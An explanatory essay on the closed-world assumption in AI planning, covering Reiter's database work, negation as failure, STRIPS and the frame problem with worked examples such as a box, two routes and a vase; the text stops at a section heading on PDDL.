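# The closed-world assumption in AI planning, and whether it confines a planner

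## What a planner's model contains and what it leaves out

An AI planner is a program that searches, before acting, for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one in which its goal holds. It works from a model, a stored description of facts, objects and actions, which in most systems a person writes by hand. No model covers everything, so every planner needs a way to handle what its model omits. Most early planners did this in the simplest way. They followed the closed-world assumption, the rule that a positive statement is false if the planner cannot derive it from the stored facts, and similar rules for objects and changes that are not in the model.

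### States, actions and plans

*Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, part of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's online textbook at artint.info, describes a delivery robot called Rob that moves between a coffee shop, a mail room, a laboratory and Sam's office. The model describes each situation with five features: where Rob is, whether Rob has coffee, whether Sam wants coffee, whether mail is waiting, and whether Rob is carrying the mail. A state gives a value to every feature, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. The model treats these as the only possible situations.

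An action's precondition specifies when the robot can carry it out, and its effect specifies how the state changes. To pick up coffee, Rob must be at the coffee shop and must not already have coffee; afterwards Rob has coffee. To deliver it, Rob must be in Sam's office with coffee, but Sam need not want any; afterwards Rob has no coffee and Sam does not want any. The simplest kind of goal is a condition on the final state, such as Sam not wanting coffee. The textbook also describes maintenance goals, which must hold in every state the robot passes through and are often used for safety.

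A plan is a sequence of actions that leads to a state where the goal holds, with each action's preconditions met when the robot takes it. If Rob is in Sam's office without coffee and Sam wants some, Rob can go to the coffee shop, pick up coffee, go back to the office, and deliver it.

Listing all the states one by one soon becomes hopeless, so planners usually build states out of small statements. *Parallel Lifted Planning via Semi-Naive Datalog Evaluation* (2026) gives the definition in its current form. A planning task consists of a set of predicates (words for properties and relations), a set of actions, a set of objects, an initial state and a goal. A predicate applied to particular objects makes a ground atom, such as At(Rob, lab), and a state is simply the set of ground atoms that hold in it. If *s* is the current state and *a* an action whose precondition *s* satisfies, the next state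 is

s′ = (s \ eff⁻(a)) ∪ eff⁺(a)

where eff⁻(a) contains the atoms that the action makes false and eff⁺(a) those that it makes true. In words: take the old state, strike out the first set, add the second, and keep whatever remains.

### Where the search happens

STRIPS, the planner that controlled Shakey, one of the first robots to use AI, established much of this vocabulary. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) described it as searching "a space of 'world models'", each a collection of logical formulas. The simplest way to search this space would be to apply every available action to the initial model, then to each of the resulting models, and so on until the goal follows from one of them. Fikes and Nilsson expected the tree of models to grow too large for that, so they had STRIPS look for actions that would supply what was missing from a proof of the goal. Suppose the goal is for the robot to be at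 *b* and the initial model places it at *a*. The program tries to prove the goal from the model and fails. It then looks for an action whose effect would let the proof continue, and finds goto(m, b), the action of going from some place *m* to *b*. The precondition of that action, being at *m*, becomes a new subgoal. The initial model satisfies it with *m* = *a*, so the plan is goto(a, b).

The robot does not move while the program plans. In a footnote, Fikes and Nilsson distinguish an "operator", which the program applies to a model during planning, from the associated action routine: "Execution of action routines actually causes the robot to take actions." The search therefore compares descriptions with other descriptions. How closely the world matches the final description after the robot acts depends on how well the model describes the actions and their surroundings, and further search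 in the same model cannot determine that.

Basic planning avoids the difficulty by assuming that it doesn't arise. *Artificial Intelligence* (artint.info, second edition), the textbook that features Rob, assumes that there is one agent, that the agent can predict the consequences of its actions, that no outside event changes the environment, and that the agent can fully observe the current state. These conditions hold in an exercise that stipulates them, but mostly not in an office where people carry their own coffee around.

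### "False" and "not known to be true"

The negation of an atom is true exactly when the atom is false, and logicians call both atoms and their negations literals. A stored record can contain an atom, its negation, or neither. The last case causes trouble because a missing atom can be read in two different ways.

artint.info's *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, another section of the textbook, illustrates one of them with a house's wiring. The user tells the system which switches are up, and the system concludes that all the others are down. This saves the user a good deal of tedious typing. It also commits the system to a claim about the record: the position of a switch is missing because the switch is down, and never because nobody looked. The other reading is the open-world assumption, on which a statement that the system can neither derive nor refute is unknown.

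The record does not settle whether to use the open or the closed reading. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) gives the example of Service F, a piece of software that may go into production if it has passed its unit tests and has approval. The record shows that it passed the tests but contains nothing about approval. The right response is to ask someone under the open reading and to refuse under the closed one. Even when the instructions state which reading to use, a program can fail to apply it. Belardinelli and colleagues gave six language models 320 cases, each under three different rules (open, closed, and closed only for predicates marked as complete). The weakest model, Llama 4 Scout, answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly, but it got all three versions right in only 18 per cent of the 192 cases where the answer depends on the rule. Llama 4 Maverick got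 all three right in 99 per cent of those cases, so the task is clear enough and the errors come from the models.

A classical planner never faces this choice, since the definition of a state has already made it. Atoms outside the set are false.

### Four things a model can close

The closed-world assumption is one of four closures in the definition of a planning task. They fail in different ways, but they are easy to confuse because a typical planner has all four.

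The closure of facts makes unrecorded atoms false. As Reiter put it in *On Reasoning by Default*, "Most of what we know about any world is negative", so leaving out the negative facts keeps the model much shorter. But a planner can then miss a workable plan because a true fact was also left out. Sharafi and Shahbazi (2026), in *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs*, give the example of a robot that can open a door only if it is a "secure door", which means a hinged structure made of wood. If the model contains neither the hinges nor the wood, a classical planner finds no plan, even if the real door has both. Their own planner treats missing facts as unknown and returns a plan together with the assumptions it needed, including that the door has hinges, that it is wooden, and that the lock is fitted to it.

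A classical planning task also has a fixed list of objects, and domain closure is the assumption that no others exist. This works for the rooms of a building but causes difficulty when a plan creates new objects. Sharafi and Shahbazi give the example of a customer who wants a bank account with a card and must first obtain a letter. Neither the letter nor the account exists at the start. To represent this for a classical planner, the modeller has to guess how many new objects of each type the plan will need and name them all beforehand.

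The formula for s′ already includes the closure of effects, because any atom that the action neither adds nor deletes carries over to the next state. This is the STRIPS assumption, that an action changes only what its description lists. In the textbook with the Rob example, this is an explicit rule that if Rob has coffee, Rob still has it after any action except delivering it. As the textbook notes, the rule implicitly excludes the possibility that Rob drops, drinks or loses the coffee, or that somebody steals it.

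Modellers accept such a strong rule because without it they face the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything an action leaves unchanged without listing it case by case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two statements: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. Suppose a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden. Anyone would conclude that it is now blue and in the garden, but the two statements alone imply only that it is in the garden, because neither rules out that moving it changed its colour. The full conclusion follows if we add that moving leaves colour unchanged and painting leaves position unchanged. But with M actions and N properties, where most actions don't affect most properties, we would have to add almost M times N such statements. Rob, with six actions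 and five features, would need at most 30, but a robot with thousands of each would need millions.

A model is also limited by its vocabulary. A predicate that the modeller did not include cannot appear in any state, precondition, effect or goal. Rob's model, for instance, has no feature for battery power, which the textbook mentions only as something one might add later so that Rob could recharge in the laboratory. Until someone adds it, the model cannot express "the battery is flat", even as a false or unknown statement. Such a gap is harder to notice than a missing fact, because one can still ask about a missing fact and get a wrong answer.

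The other closures depend on this one more than they appear to. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this point about effects with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Switching the refrigerator off then changes a property of every particle in the universe, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things as they were. The presumption that unmentioned things stay the same is reasonable only if the vocabulary is sensible, and the modeller chooses the vocabulary before the planner runs.

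Recent systems for unfamiliar surroundings have made the model's vocabulary less fixed, but they still depend on it. *SCOPE* (2026) treats describing the real environment "without gaps" as a central challenge for the symbolic model, and its agent enlarges the model as it explores. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) concerns robots whose models are incomplete from the outset, but it assumes that the task instructions already contain the missing object concepts and predicates, so someone still has to supply them.

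### A box, two routes and a vase

A small example shows the closures together. A robot has to bring a box from room A to room B. A doorway connects the rooms directly, and a corridor connects them by a longer route. The model has names for the robot, the box and six places: A, B, the doorway, and three stretches of corridor, c1, c2 and c3. It has two predicates, At for where a thing is and Linked for which places adjoin. The links connect A to B through the doorway, and also through c1, c2 and c3 in turn.

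There is one kind of action, push(p, q). Its precondition is that the robot and the box are both at *p* and that *p* is linked to *q*. Its effect is that both are at *q* and no longer at *p*. The initial state contains At(robot, A) and At(box, A), along with the links, and the goal is At(box, B). Leaving aside detours, two plans reach it:

- through the door, in two actions: push(A, doorway), push(doorway, B);
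- by the corridor, in four: push(A, c1), push(c1, c2), push(c2, c3), push(c3, B).

The robot and the box always move together, so the planner can reach only six states, and a reader can check the whole search by hand. The closure of facts applies even in this small model. With two things and six places, there are twelve possible atoms about position. The initial state lists two of them, and the other ten count as false because they are not listed.

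A vase stands in a doorway, but the planner's model has no name for it and no predicate for being fragile, broken or in the way. If the modeller had included the name "vase" but forgotten to record its location, the closed-world assumption would make At(vase, doorway) false, and adding that fact would correct the error. Without the name, the model has no such atom to correct. The model is the same whether the modeller never thought about vases or someone put this one there yesterday.

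A planner cannot make plans about a thing for which it has no symbol, so such an omission can look like deliberate confinement, a limit meant to keep the planner from considering or affecting something. Did the models' designers leave things out for that reason? And whatever they intended, does leaving the vase out of the model keep the robot from knocking it over?

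## The closed-world assumption: what cannot be derived is false

The closed-world assumption got its name in database research. Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, was studying programs that answer questions by deriving conclusions from stored facts and general rules. In *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977), he observed that these programs generally followed either the open or the closed reading of a missing fact, and he named the two conventions the open-world and closed-world assumptions. He presented the paper at a workshop in Toulouse that November, and it appeared in print in 1978.

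### What the assumption adds to a database

A database in Reiter's sense contains facts, such as "Air Canada flight 203 connects Toronto and Vancouver", and rules, such as "all flights from Boston to Los Angeles serve meals". For each type of thing (flights, cities, airlines) it also has a fixed list of names, which logicians call constants. Combining the predicates with the constants gives all the ground atoms that the database can express. Reiter's rule is to take every one of these atoms that does not follow from the database and add its negation. If DB is the database and DB ⊬ P(c) means that there is no proof of P(c) from it, the additions are

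N = { ¬P(c) : DB ⊬ P(c) }

where P is any predicate and c any suitable sequence of constants. A closed-world answer to a question is one that follows from DB and N together.

A database can imply facts that it doesn't list. Reiter gives the example of an inventory with three suppliers (Acme, Foobar and AAA) and seven parts, four of which are widgets, so there are 21 possible statements of the form "x supplies y". The supplies table has three entries: Acme supplies part p1, and AAA supplies widgets w3 and w4. But the database also has a table of subparts, a rule that Foobar supplies all widgets, and a rule that whoever supplies a part also supplies its subparts. Eight more statements can be derived from these, so the closed-world assumption makes only the remaining ten false, rather than all eighteen that are missing from the supplies table.

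### Who does not teach B?

If a database has facts but no rules, every atom missing from the list is false. Reiter illustrates this with four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The database contains four facts about who teaches whom:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | teaches | teaches | |
| **b** | | teaches | |
| **c** | | | teaches |
| **d** | | | |

If asked who does not teach B, most people would look at the table and answer c and d. Under the open-world assumption, the program finds no one, because the four facts do not rule out that c and d teach B too. To get the expected answer, someone would have to enter the negative facts as well, eight in all, one for each blank cell. Under the closed-world assumption, N already contains all eight, so the answer is c and d.

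Here there are only twice as many negative facts as positive ones, but the ratio quickly grows. If a predicate has k places and each can take n constants, there are n^k ground atoms. *On Negative Information in Deductive Databases* (Suchenek and Sunderraman, 1990) describes a database of five orders, using a predicate with places for order number, part, supplier, quantity and delivery date. A full list of the negative facts would have to include that there is no order number 7348 with supplier S1 for 57,942 units of part R3, due on 29 January 1990, and a vast number of equally useless facts.

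### Answering questions without the negative facts

A program could not store N for any database of realistic size, and Reiter proved that it does not need to. An atomic query asks about a single predicate, as in "Who teaches B?" As long as DB and N do not contradict each other, an atomic query has the same answers under both assumptions. The program can therefore split a more complicated question into atomic queries, answer those from DB alone, and combine the results:

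- for "or", it merges the two sets of answers;
- for "and", it keeps the answers that the sets have in common;
- for "not", it subtracts the answers from the full list of constants;
- for "there is some y such that", it finds the answers with a column for y and then deletes that column.

To find out who does not teach B, the program looks up who does, gets a and b, and removes them from the list of four teachers, so it needs no negative facts.

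Suppose we query the inventory for suppliers that supply a widget that is a subpart of p1 but do not supply p3. The widgets that are subparts of p1 are w1 and w2, and Foobar and Acme supply them. Only Acme supplies p3, so removing it from the list of all suppliers leaves Foobar and AAA. The answer is Foobar, the only supplier that meets both conditions.

The program has to take the steps in the right order. To find which teachers have a student they do not teach, it should take all twelve pairs of teacher and student, subtract the four in the table, and then delete the column of students, which leaves all four teachers. If it instead found the teachers who teach somebody (a, b and c) and subtracted them from the full list, it would get only d, the teacher who teaches nobody.

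Splitting up questions in this way doesn't work under the open-world assumption. Suppose a database contains only the fact that Smith is either a pilot or a steward. Smith is then an answer to "Who is a pilot or a steward?" but not to "Who is a pilot?" or "Who is a steward?", so merging the answers to the two simpler questions leaves Smith out.

### When a flight is merely unknown

Reiter wrote that leaving the negative facts implicit "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". We could not use the convention, he said, if we did not know whether teacher a teaches C. He thought most applications met this condition and gave airlines as an example. An airline's database lists every flight and the cities it connects. If the database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, Reiter concludes that the flight does not connect them.

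If flight 103 does go to Toulouse but nobody has entered it yet, the program still finds no entry and concludes that the flight does not connect Vancouver and Toulouse. This conclusion is false, although the program has followed its rules correctly. For the same reason, a list of cities with no direct flight from Vancouver will wrongly include Toulouse, and a program that plans journeys from this database will send a passenger between the two cities through another city or report that there is no route.

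When someone enters the flight, the program withdraws its conclusion. This is nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Apt and Bol (1994), in *Logic Programming and Negation*, distinguish two reasons for reasoning this way. If the timetable is complete, one could in principle list every connection that does not exist, and the convention just makes that list unnecessary. If the information is incomplete, the program draws a conclusion without enough evidence and may have to withdraw it. Only the first reason directly justifies the closed-world assumption.

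A missing fact can also lead to a positive conclusion that is false. artint.info defines an empty course as one in which no student is enrolled. The definition relies on the closed-world assumption, since a list of enrolments does not prove that nobody else has enrolled. If the enrolments for one course are missing, the program concludes that the course is empty, and the university may cancel a class that has students. The same can happen with an action's precondition. Suppose a robot may push a box into a doorway only if there is no obstacle in the doorway. If an obstacle is there but has not been recorded, the precondition holds in the model, and the planner may choose the action.

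The choice of predicates also affects what the program concludes from a missing entry. Suchenek and Sunderraman consider a database that records which orders are late. With a predicate for "delayed", an order without an entry counts as on time. If most orders are late, it takes fewer entries to use a predicate for "on time" and list the few that are, and then an order without an entry counts as late. So if nobody knows whether an order is late, the program's conclusion depends on which predicate the modeller chose.

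### Why "Pa or Pb" leads to a contradiction

Someone might know that flight 103 goes to Toulouse or Lyon without knowing which. Recording this makes the closed-world assumption contradict the database. Reiter illustrates the problem using a database whose only statement is "Pa or Pb". Neither Pa nor Pb can be derived from it, because either could be false if the other is true, so the assumption adds both ¬Pa and ¬Pb. Together these contradict "Pa or Pb". In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the program could prove anything.

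In another of Reiter's examples, a database contains the rule that each of four people is in one of two cities, and it gives the location of two of them. Under the open-world assumption, the program can derive that each of the other two is in one of the cities, but not which one. Under the closed-world assumption, it can derive that each of them is in neither city, which contradicts the rule.

Reiter proved that the problem cannot arise in a consistent Horn database. A Horn clause is a disjunction with at most one positive literal. It can be a fact, a rule with a single conclusion ("if B₁ and B₂, then H"), or a prohibition ("not both B₁ and B₂"). "Pa or Pb" has two positive literals, so it is not a Horn clause.

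Reiter's paper omits the proofs, but the argument is short. Suppose every atom that follows from the database is true and every other atom is false. All the facts are then true. If a rule's conditions are true, they follow from the database, so its conclusion also follows and is true. A prohibition could fail only if all the atoms it jointly forbids followed from the database, but then the database would already be inconsistent. Every statement in DB is therefore true, and every statement in N is true by construction, so the two cannot contradict each other. With "Pa or Pb", the same procedure makes both atoms false, so the disjunction is false.

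Some non-Horn databases are also safe. If we add Pa to "Pa or Pb", for example, N contains ¬Pb but not ¬Pa, so there is no contradiction. Reiter knew of no exact test for whether a database is safe.

A state in classical planning is a set of atoms, which is the simplest kind of Horn database, so the contradiction never arises there. But a set of atoms cannot express that a box is in one of two stretches of corridor without saying which. The modeller has to choose one stretch or leave out the box's location, and the planner then treats the box as definitely there or as nowhere.

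Jack Minker's generalized closed-world assumption of 1982 avoids this problem by making an atom false only if it is false in every minimal model. A model is an assignment of truth values that makes the database true, and it is minimal if changing one or more of its true atoms to false would always make the database false. "Pa or Pb" has two minimal models, one in which only Pa is true and one in which only Pb is. Neither atom is false in both, so the assumption makes neither false, but it still makes an unrelated atom such as Pc false.

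Minker's rule is only a partial repair. Exactly one of Pa and Pb is true in each minimal model, but the rule adds only negations of single atoms, so it does not let us conclude that Pa and Pb are not both true. Checking the minimal models can also take far more computation than answering Reiter's atomic queries. In *Answering Non-Monotonic Queries in Relational Data Exchange*, Hernich (2011) found Reiter's assumption too strong and Minker's too weak for answering questions about data translated from one database into another.

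### No proof exists, or the search for one has failed

Keith Clark presented a closely related idea at the same workshop in Toulouse. Denecker, Truszczynski and Vennekens (2017) note that he and Reiter developed their ideas independently. In *Negation as Failure*, Clark (1978) proposed a rule by which a program infers not-P if every possible proof of P fails. Reiter pointed out that his own assumption was close to negation in PLANNER and Prolog, programming languages in which "not" means "not provable".

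The closed-world assumption makes P false if no proof of P exists, whereas negation as failure makes P false if the program's search for a proof ends without finding one. The difference matters in practice because, as Apt and Bol explain, no procedure can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, but a program can detect when its own search has ended.

The closed-world assumption and negation as failure give different results in a database whose only rule is "p if p". There is no proof of p, so the closed-world assumption makes p false. But a program searching for a proof of p applies the rule, which requires it to prove p, so it applies the rule again and never stops. Because the search never fails, negation as failure gives no answer. Clark justified negation as failure using a "completed" database, in which the conditions listed for a statement are the only ones that can make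 it true, so "if" becomes "if and only if". Completing "p if p" gives "p if and only if p", which holds whether p is true or false (artint.info).

The answers that negation as failure gives also depend on how the rules are written. Suchenek and Sunderraman give the example of Pat, who is Gary's parent and so must be either his father or his mother. One program has the rule that Pat is Gary's father if Pat is his parent and not his mother. Another has the rule that Pat is Gary's mother if Pat is his parent and not his father. The two rules are equivalent in classical logic, but the programs give different answers when asked whether Pat is Gary's father. The first answers yes because it finds no proof that Pat is his mother. The second answers no because it has no rule for proving that anyone is a father. Reiter's assumption would produce a contradiction in both programs, as it does with "Pa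 or Pb".

### Things with two names and things with none

Two other assumptions usually accompany the closed-world assumption, and *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (Reiter, 1981) lists them separately. The unique name assumption is that different names stand for different things. The domain closure assumption is that nothing exists except what the database names.

For the table of teachers, N contains the statements that d does not teach A, does not teach B and does not teach C. These do not imply that d teaches nobody, because there could be a fourth student whom the database does not name. We need domain closure to rule that out.

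The need for unique names is harder to see. If c and d were two names for the same person, it would be false that d does not teach C, since c does. But the 1977 rule adds the negation without considering this possibility. Reiter (1983), in *A Sound and Sometimes Complete Query Evaluation Algorithm for Relational Databases*, made the dependence explicit by writing out the closed-world assumption for a whole table as a single formula. If the table shows only that supplier A supplies part p1 and supplier B supplies part p2, the formula is

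Supplies(x, y) ↔ (x = A ∧ y = p1) ∨ (x = B ∧ y = p2)

This implies that B does not supply p1 only if we add that A and B are different suppliers and that p1 and p2 are different parts. If A and B were two names for the same company, B would supply p1.

Reiter used this to describe an unknown supplier. Suppose somebody supplies part p3, and it may be A, B or someone else. Reiter calls this supplier w, adds the pair (w, p3) to the formula, and does not assume that w is different from A or B. One can still prove that A does not supply p2, but rightly can no longer prove that A does not supply p3, because A might be w. Here the closed-world assumption holds for the whole table, while the unique name assumption holds for only some of the names. This approach can record partial ignorance without the contradiction that "A or B supplies p3" would cause under the 1977 rule.

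Domain closure can also hold without unique names. *Relational Theories with Null Values and Non-Herbrand Stable Models* returns to "Pa or Pb", assuming that everything is named a or b but that both names may refer to the same object. Besides the minimal models in which only Pa or only Pb is true, there is now one in which both are true because a and b are the same object.

In planning, domain closure matters most when the goal concerns every object of some kind. If the goal is for every box to be in room B, the planner checks only the boxes in its model. Even if its information about those boxes is complete and correct, there may still be a box in room A that nobody put in the model.

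## STRIPS: what an action does not mention stays the same

The closed-world assumption fills in the missing facts of a single state, but a planner has to work out a new state after each action. For most facts in the new state, its only evidence is that they held in the previous one. STRIPS, the 1971 planner that controlled the robot Shakey, assumed that any fact an action does not mention stays the same. Later planners dropped its theorem prover and search method but kept this rule.

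### Gathering three boxes

Fikes and Nilsson described an action in three parts. The precondition is a formula that must follow from the current model before the planner can apply the action. The delete list contains the formulas that may stop being true, and the add list contains those that become true. Their description of push(k, m, n), in which the robot pushes object *k* from *m* to *n*, is short:

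- precondition: the robot is at *m*, and *k* is at *m*;
- delete list: the robot is at *m*; *k* is at *m*;
- add list: the robot is at *n*; *k* is at *n*.

The planner then updates the model using the formula for s′, with the delete list as eff⁻(a) and the add list as eff⁺(a). It deletes before it adds, which matters when an atom is on both lists. For example, pushing a box from *m* to *m* deletes the box's position and then restores it. If the planner added first, the box would end up with no position.

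In Fikes and Nilsson's worked example, the robot starts at *a* and has to gather three boxes from *b*, *c* and *d* in one place. STRIPS found a plan with four actions, using push and the simpler action goto, which moves only the robot:

| After | Robot | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | a | b | c | d |
| goto(a, c) | c | b | c | d |
| push(Box 2, c, b) | b | b | b | d |
| goto(b, d) | d | b | b | d |
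| push(Box 3, d, b) | b | b | b | b |

There are sixteen entries below the starting row. Six differ from the entry above them because an action's add or delete list changed them. The other ten stay the same because no action mentioned them.

### 470 things that do not happen

Suppose a model has 10 actions and 50 facts that can change, and each action changes 3 of them. Of the 500 pairs of an action and a fact, 30 are effects, which the modeller has to state in any system. In ordinary logic, each of the other 470 pairs needs a statement that the action leaves the fact unchanged. Logicians call such a statement a frame axiom, and an example is "Pushing box 1 leaves the light as it was."

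Variables help a little, because one axiom can cover every object and every colour of paint. Reiter still expected a "vast number" of axioms, since objects also stay where they are when someone switches on a light or speaks, and when it thunders.

A program that has all these axioms must use them, and in this example it would need 47 at every step just to establish that most things have not changed. Cordell Green's QA3, an earlier system at the same institute, planned entirely by proving theorems. According to Fikes and Nilsson, it could not solve the three-box problem above, only an easier version that took two actions.

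STRIPS proves theorems only within a single model and produces the next model by editing lists of formulas. Fikes and Nilsson expected most of a robot's model to describe rooms, walls and doors, which the robot's actions do not change. Their program therefore stores each formula once and records only how each new model differs from the initial one. At the end of the three-box plan, the record consists of three deletions and three additions, regardless of the number of walls in the building.

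### The closed-world assumption in reverse

Reiter treated the STRIPS assumption as a default rule, which allows a conclusion as long as nothing known contradicts it. He called it "in some sense a dual" of the closed-world assumption. A program using the closed-world assumption concludes that P is false if it fails to prove P, while a program using the STRIPS assumption concludes that P is true after an action if it fails to prove that P is false. In Reiter's example, someone paints box 7 blue, and the program must then work out where cube 33 is. It tries to prove that the cube is not at its old location, fails, and concludes that the cube is still there.

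The closed-world assumption lets the modeller omit negative facts, whereas the STRIPS assumption lets the modeller omit frame axioms, which Reiter counted as positive knowledge.

When a state is a set of atoms, false atoms carry over along with true ones, because an atom missing before an action is still missing afterwards unless the action adds it. The closed-world assumption therefore has to supply the negative facts only once, for the initial state, and the STRIPS assumption carries them forward from there. It also carries mistakes forward, so an obstacle wrongly left out of the initial state is missing from every later state until an action in the plan adds it.

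The STRIPS assumption can also cause a mistake when the initial state is complete and correct. Suppose the modeller does include the vase, with the atoms At(vase, doorway) and Intact(vase), but leaves the description of push unchanged. Both atoms remain in the state after push(A, doorway), so in the model the box is now in the doorway with an unbroken vase.

### Deleting a fact without denying it

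In the original STRIPS, deleting an atom did not make it false. Fikes and Nilsson's models could contain any formula of first-order logic, and a theorem prover determined what followed from them, so an atom missing from the model was merely unproved. Fikes and Nilsson therefore defined the delete list as the clauses that "might no longer be true".

Action descriptions in STRIPS rely on being able to leave facts unspecified. Moving the robot deletes any record of the direction it is facing and adds no new one. Pushing one box up against another deletes the first box's coordinates and records only that the boxes are next to each other. The robot still faces some direction and the box still has coordinates, but the model no longer specifies them. If we give the same descriptions to a planner whose states are sets of atoms, with any missing atom taken as false, the robot faces no direction and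 the box has no coordinates. The goal that the robot not face the window would then count as achieved as soon as the robot moved.

The closure of effects in classical planning comes from STRIPS, but the closure of facts came from elsewhere. Researchers combined the two when they replaced arbitrary formulas with sets of atoms, which they had good reason to do.

### How a true statement can ruin the model

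Arbitrary formulas cause trouble when an action makes one of them false without mentioning it. Suppose the program has used the coordinates of two boxes to derive that they are next to each other, and has stored that conclusion. If the robot then pushes one box away, the program must also discard the conclusion, although the delete list contains only the box's coordinates. Fikes and Nilsson dealt with part of this problem by attaching to each derived statement a list of the basic facts it depends on. The program stops using the statement once any of those facts is deleted.

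This does not help with a statement the modeller entered directly. The logician Vladimir Lifschitz pointed out this difficulty in *On the Semantics of STRIPS* (1987). McCarthy's note *Formalization of STRIPS in Situation Calculus* (1985), whose published text cites Lifschitz's paper, describes it as an instability in which adding a true statement to the database can make the database inconsistent after a later action.

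Suppose the only box is in room A, and someone adds the true statement "every box is in room A" to the model. The robot then pushes the box into the doorway. The planner deletes At(box, A) and adds At(box, doorway), but the general statement stays because it is not on the delete list, and it still implies that the box is in room A. If the model also contains the rule that an object cannot be in two places at once, the model is now inconsistent.

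Every statement follows from a contradiction, so STRIPS could now prove any goal and might return a single push as a complete plan for turning on the light.

Lifschitz's repair was to state what must be true of the world for the add and delete lists to be trustworthy. He called the description of an action sound if three things hold in every state that satisfies the precondition:

- the robot can carry out the action;
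- every atom that was true before and is not on the delete list is still true afterwards;
- everything on the add list is true afterwards.

He also let formulas more complex than atoms appear in the initial model or on an add list only if they are true in every possible state. The rule that nothing is in two places at once qualifies, but "every box is in room A" does not.

Lifschitz proved that under these conditions, if the initial model is true, then every model the planner computes is true of the state the actions really produce. The proof takes one action at a time. If the current model is true and the precondition follows from it, the precondition is also true, so the robot can carry out the action. Each formula in the next model is either new or kept from the current one. The new formulas are true because the description is sound. A kept atom is true because it was not on the delete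 list, and a kept complex formula is true because it is true in every state.

A computer has since checked a version of this proof for modern planning problems. *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, in the Archive of Formal Proofs, restricts models to atoms and extends the theorem to negative facts. The extension requires two more conditions. An atom that was false must stay false unless the action adds it, and an atom that the action deletes without adding it again must become false. The second condition makes the closed reading of a deletion part of the definition.

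The theorem takes the STRIPS assumption as a premise and does not show that it is true of any real action. Suppose pushing the box into the doorway breaks the vase. Intact(vase) changes from true to false, but it is not on the delete list, so the description of push is unsound and the theorem does not apply to plans that use it. Nobody can discover this by examining the model alone, because soundness depends on whether the model matches the world.

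### Successor state axioms

McCarthy's note also expresses the STRIPS update as a single axiom. If the action's precondition holds, a statement is in the database after the action if and only if either the action adds it, or it was already there and the action does not delete it. McCarthy distinguished being in the database from being true. Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, used axioms of much the same form to describe the world itself.

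The situation calculus is a logical language in which every changeable statement has an extra place for the situation it is about. The expression do(a, s) stands for the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*. For each changeable property F, Reiter's method produces a successor state axiom:

F(x, do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ (F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s))

Here γ⁺ covers all the ways an action can make F true of *x*, and γ⁻ covers all the ways an action can make it false. So F holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not make it false.

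For the position of the box in the running example, the axiom is

At(box, y, do(a, s)) ↔ ∃p (a = push(p, y)) ∨ (At(box, y, s) ∧ ¬∃q (a = push(y, q)))

The box is at *y* after an action if the robot has just pushed it there, or if it was there before and the robot has not just pushed it away. Switching on a light is neither kind of push, so the box stays where it is, even though the axiom does not mention lights. The axiom only requires that different action names stand for different actions, which is the unique name assumption again. In the example with 10 actions and 50 facts, 50 successor state axioms replace all 500 statements.

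This economy depends on the words "only if". Andrew Haas had suggested in 1987 that one could state which actions can produce a given change instead of listing what each action leaves alone. Lenhart Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* gives an example: if the robot was holding an object before an action and is not holding it afterward, the action was putting the object down. This implies that painting a wall does not make the robot let go. Like the rule about Rob's coffee, it also excludes accidents and theft. A successor state axiom includes two such claims for each property, about how it can become true and how it can become false.

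The list of causes must therefore be complete, but the list of facts can have gaps, so a modeller can keep the closure of effects while giving up the closure of facts. Suppose a second box is in corridor c1 or c2 and nobody knows which. A set of atoms could not express this starting state. But if the second box's axiom has the same form as the first's, we can derive that the second box is still in c1 or c2 after the first is pushed into the doorway.

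If the list of causes omits someone moving the box by hand, and someone does, a report of the box's new position contradicts the axiom. The axioms belong to ordinary logic, in which new information never overturns a conclusion, so the program withdraws nothing and a person has to rewrite the axiom.

The axioms solve the representational side of the frame problem but not the inferential side, as Thielscher (1999) explains in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*. The modeller no longer has to write hundreds of statements. But to find out whether the box is still at *y* after twenty actions, a program may have to apply the axiom twenty times, and do the same for every other fact it needs.

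STRIPS avoids this by working out a new model after each action and continuing from there. In *How to Progress a Database II*, Lin and Reiter call this step progression and use it to explain in the situation calculus what STRIPS computes. They observe that the meaning of add and delete lists had never been clear, especially for incomplete models.

### One action at a time, with nothing else going on

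Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and credited Lifschitz with a satisfactory account of it. They listed three further simplifications: only one action can happen at a time, nothing changes except through the planned actions, and actions are in effect instantaneous.

Each of these assumptions rules out something that could happen to the box. If only one action can happen at a time, a second robot cannot hold the door open while the first one pushes. If nothing else changes, no colleague can shut the door after the planner has finished. The effect of treating actions as instantaneous is harder to notice. The box is in room A in one state and in the doorway in the next, with no state in between, so the model cannot represent the box hitting a vase halfway along the route, even if the modeller has described the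 start and end of the push perfectly.

Fikes and Nilsson had seen that the state after an action often differed from the planned one. They kept the planner's assumptions and gave Shakey a separate program that checked the plan after each step. In 1993 they suggested that the field may have needed such severe simplifications to make early progress. Most research on automatic planning used the framework for many years.

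### PDDL and its open-world flag

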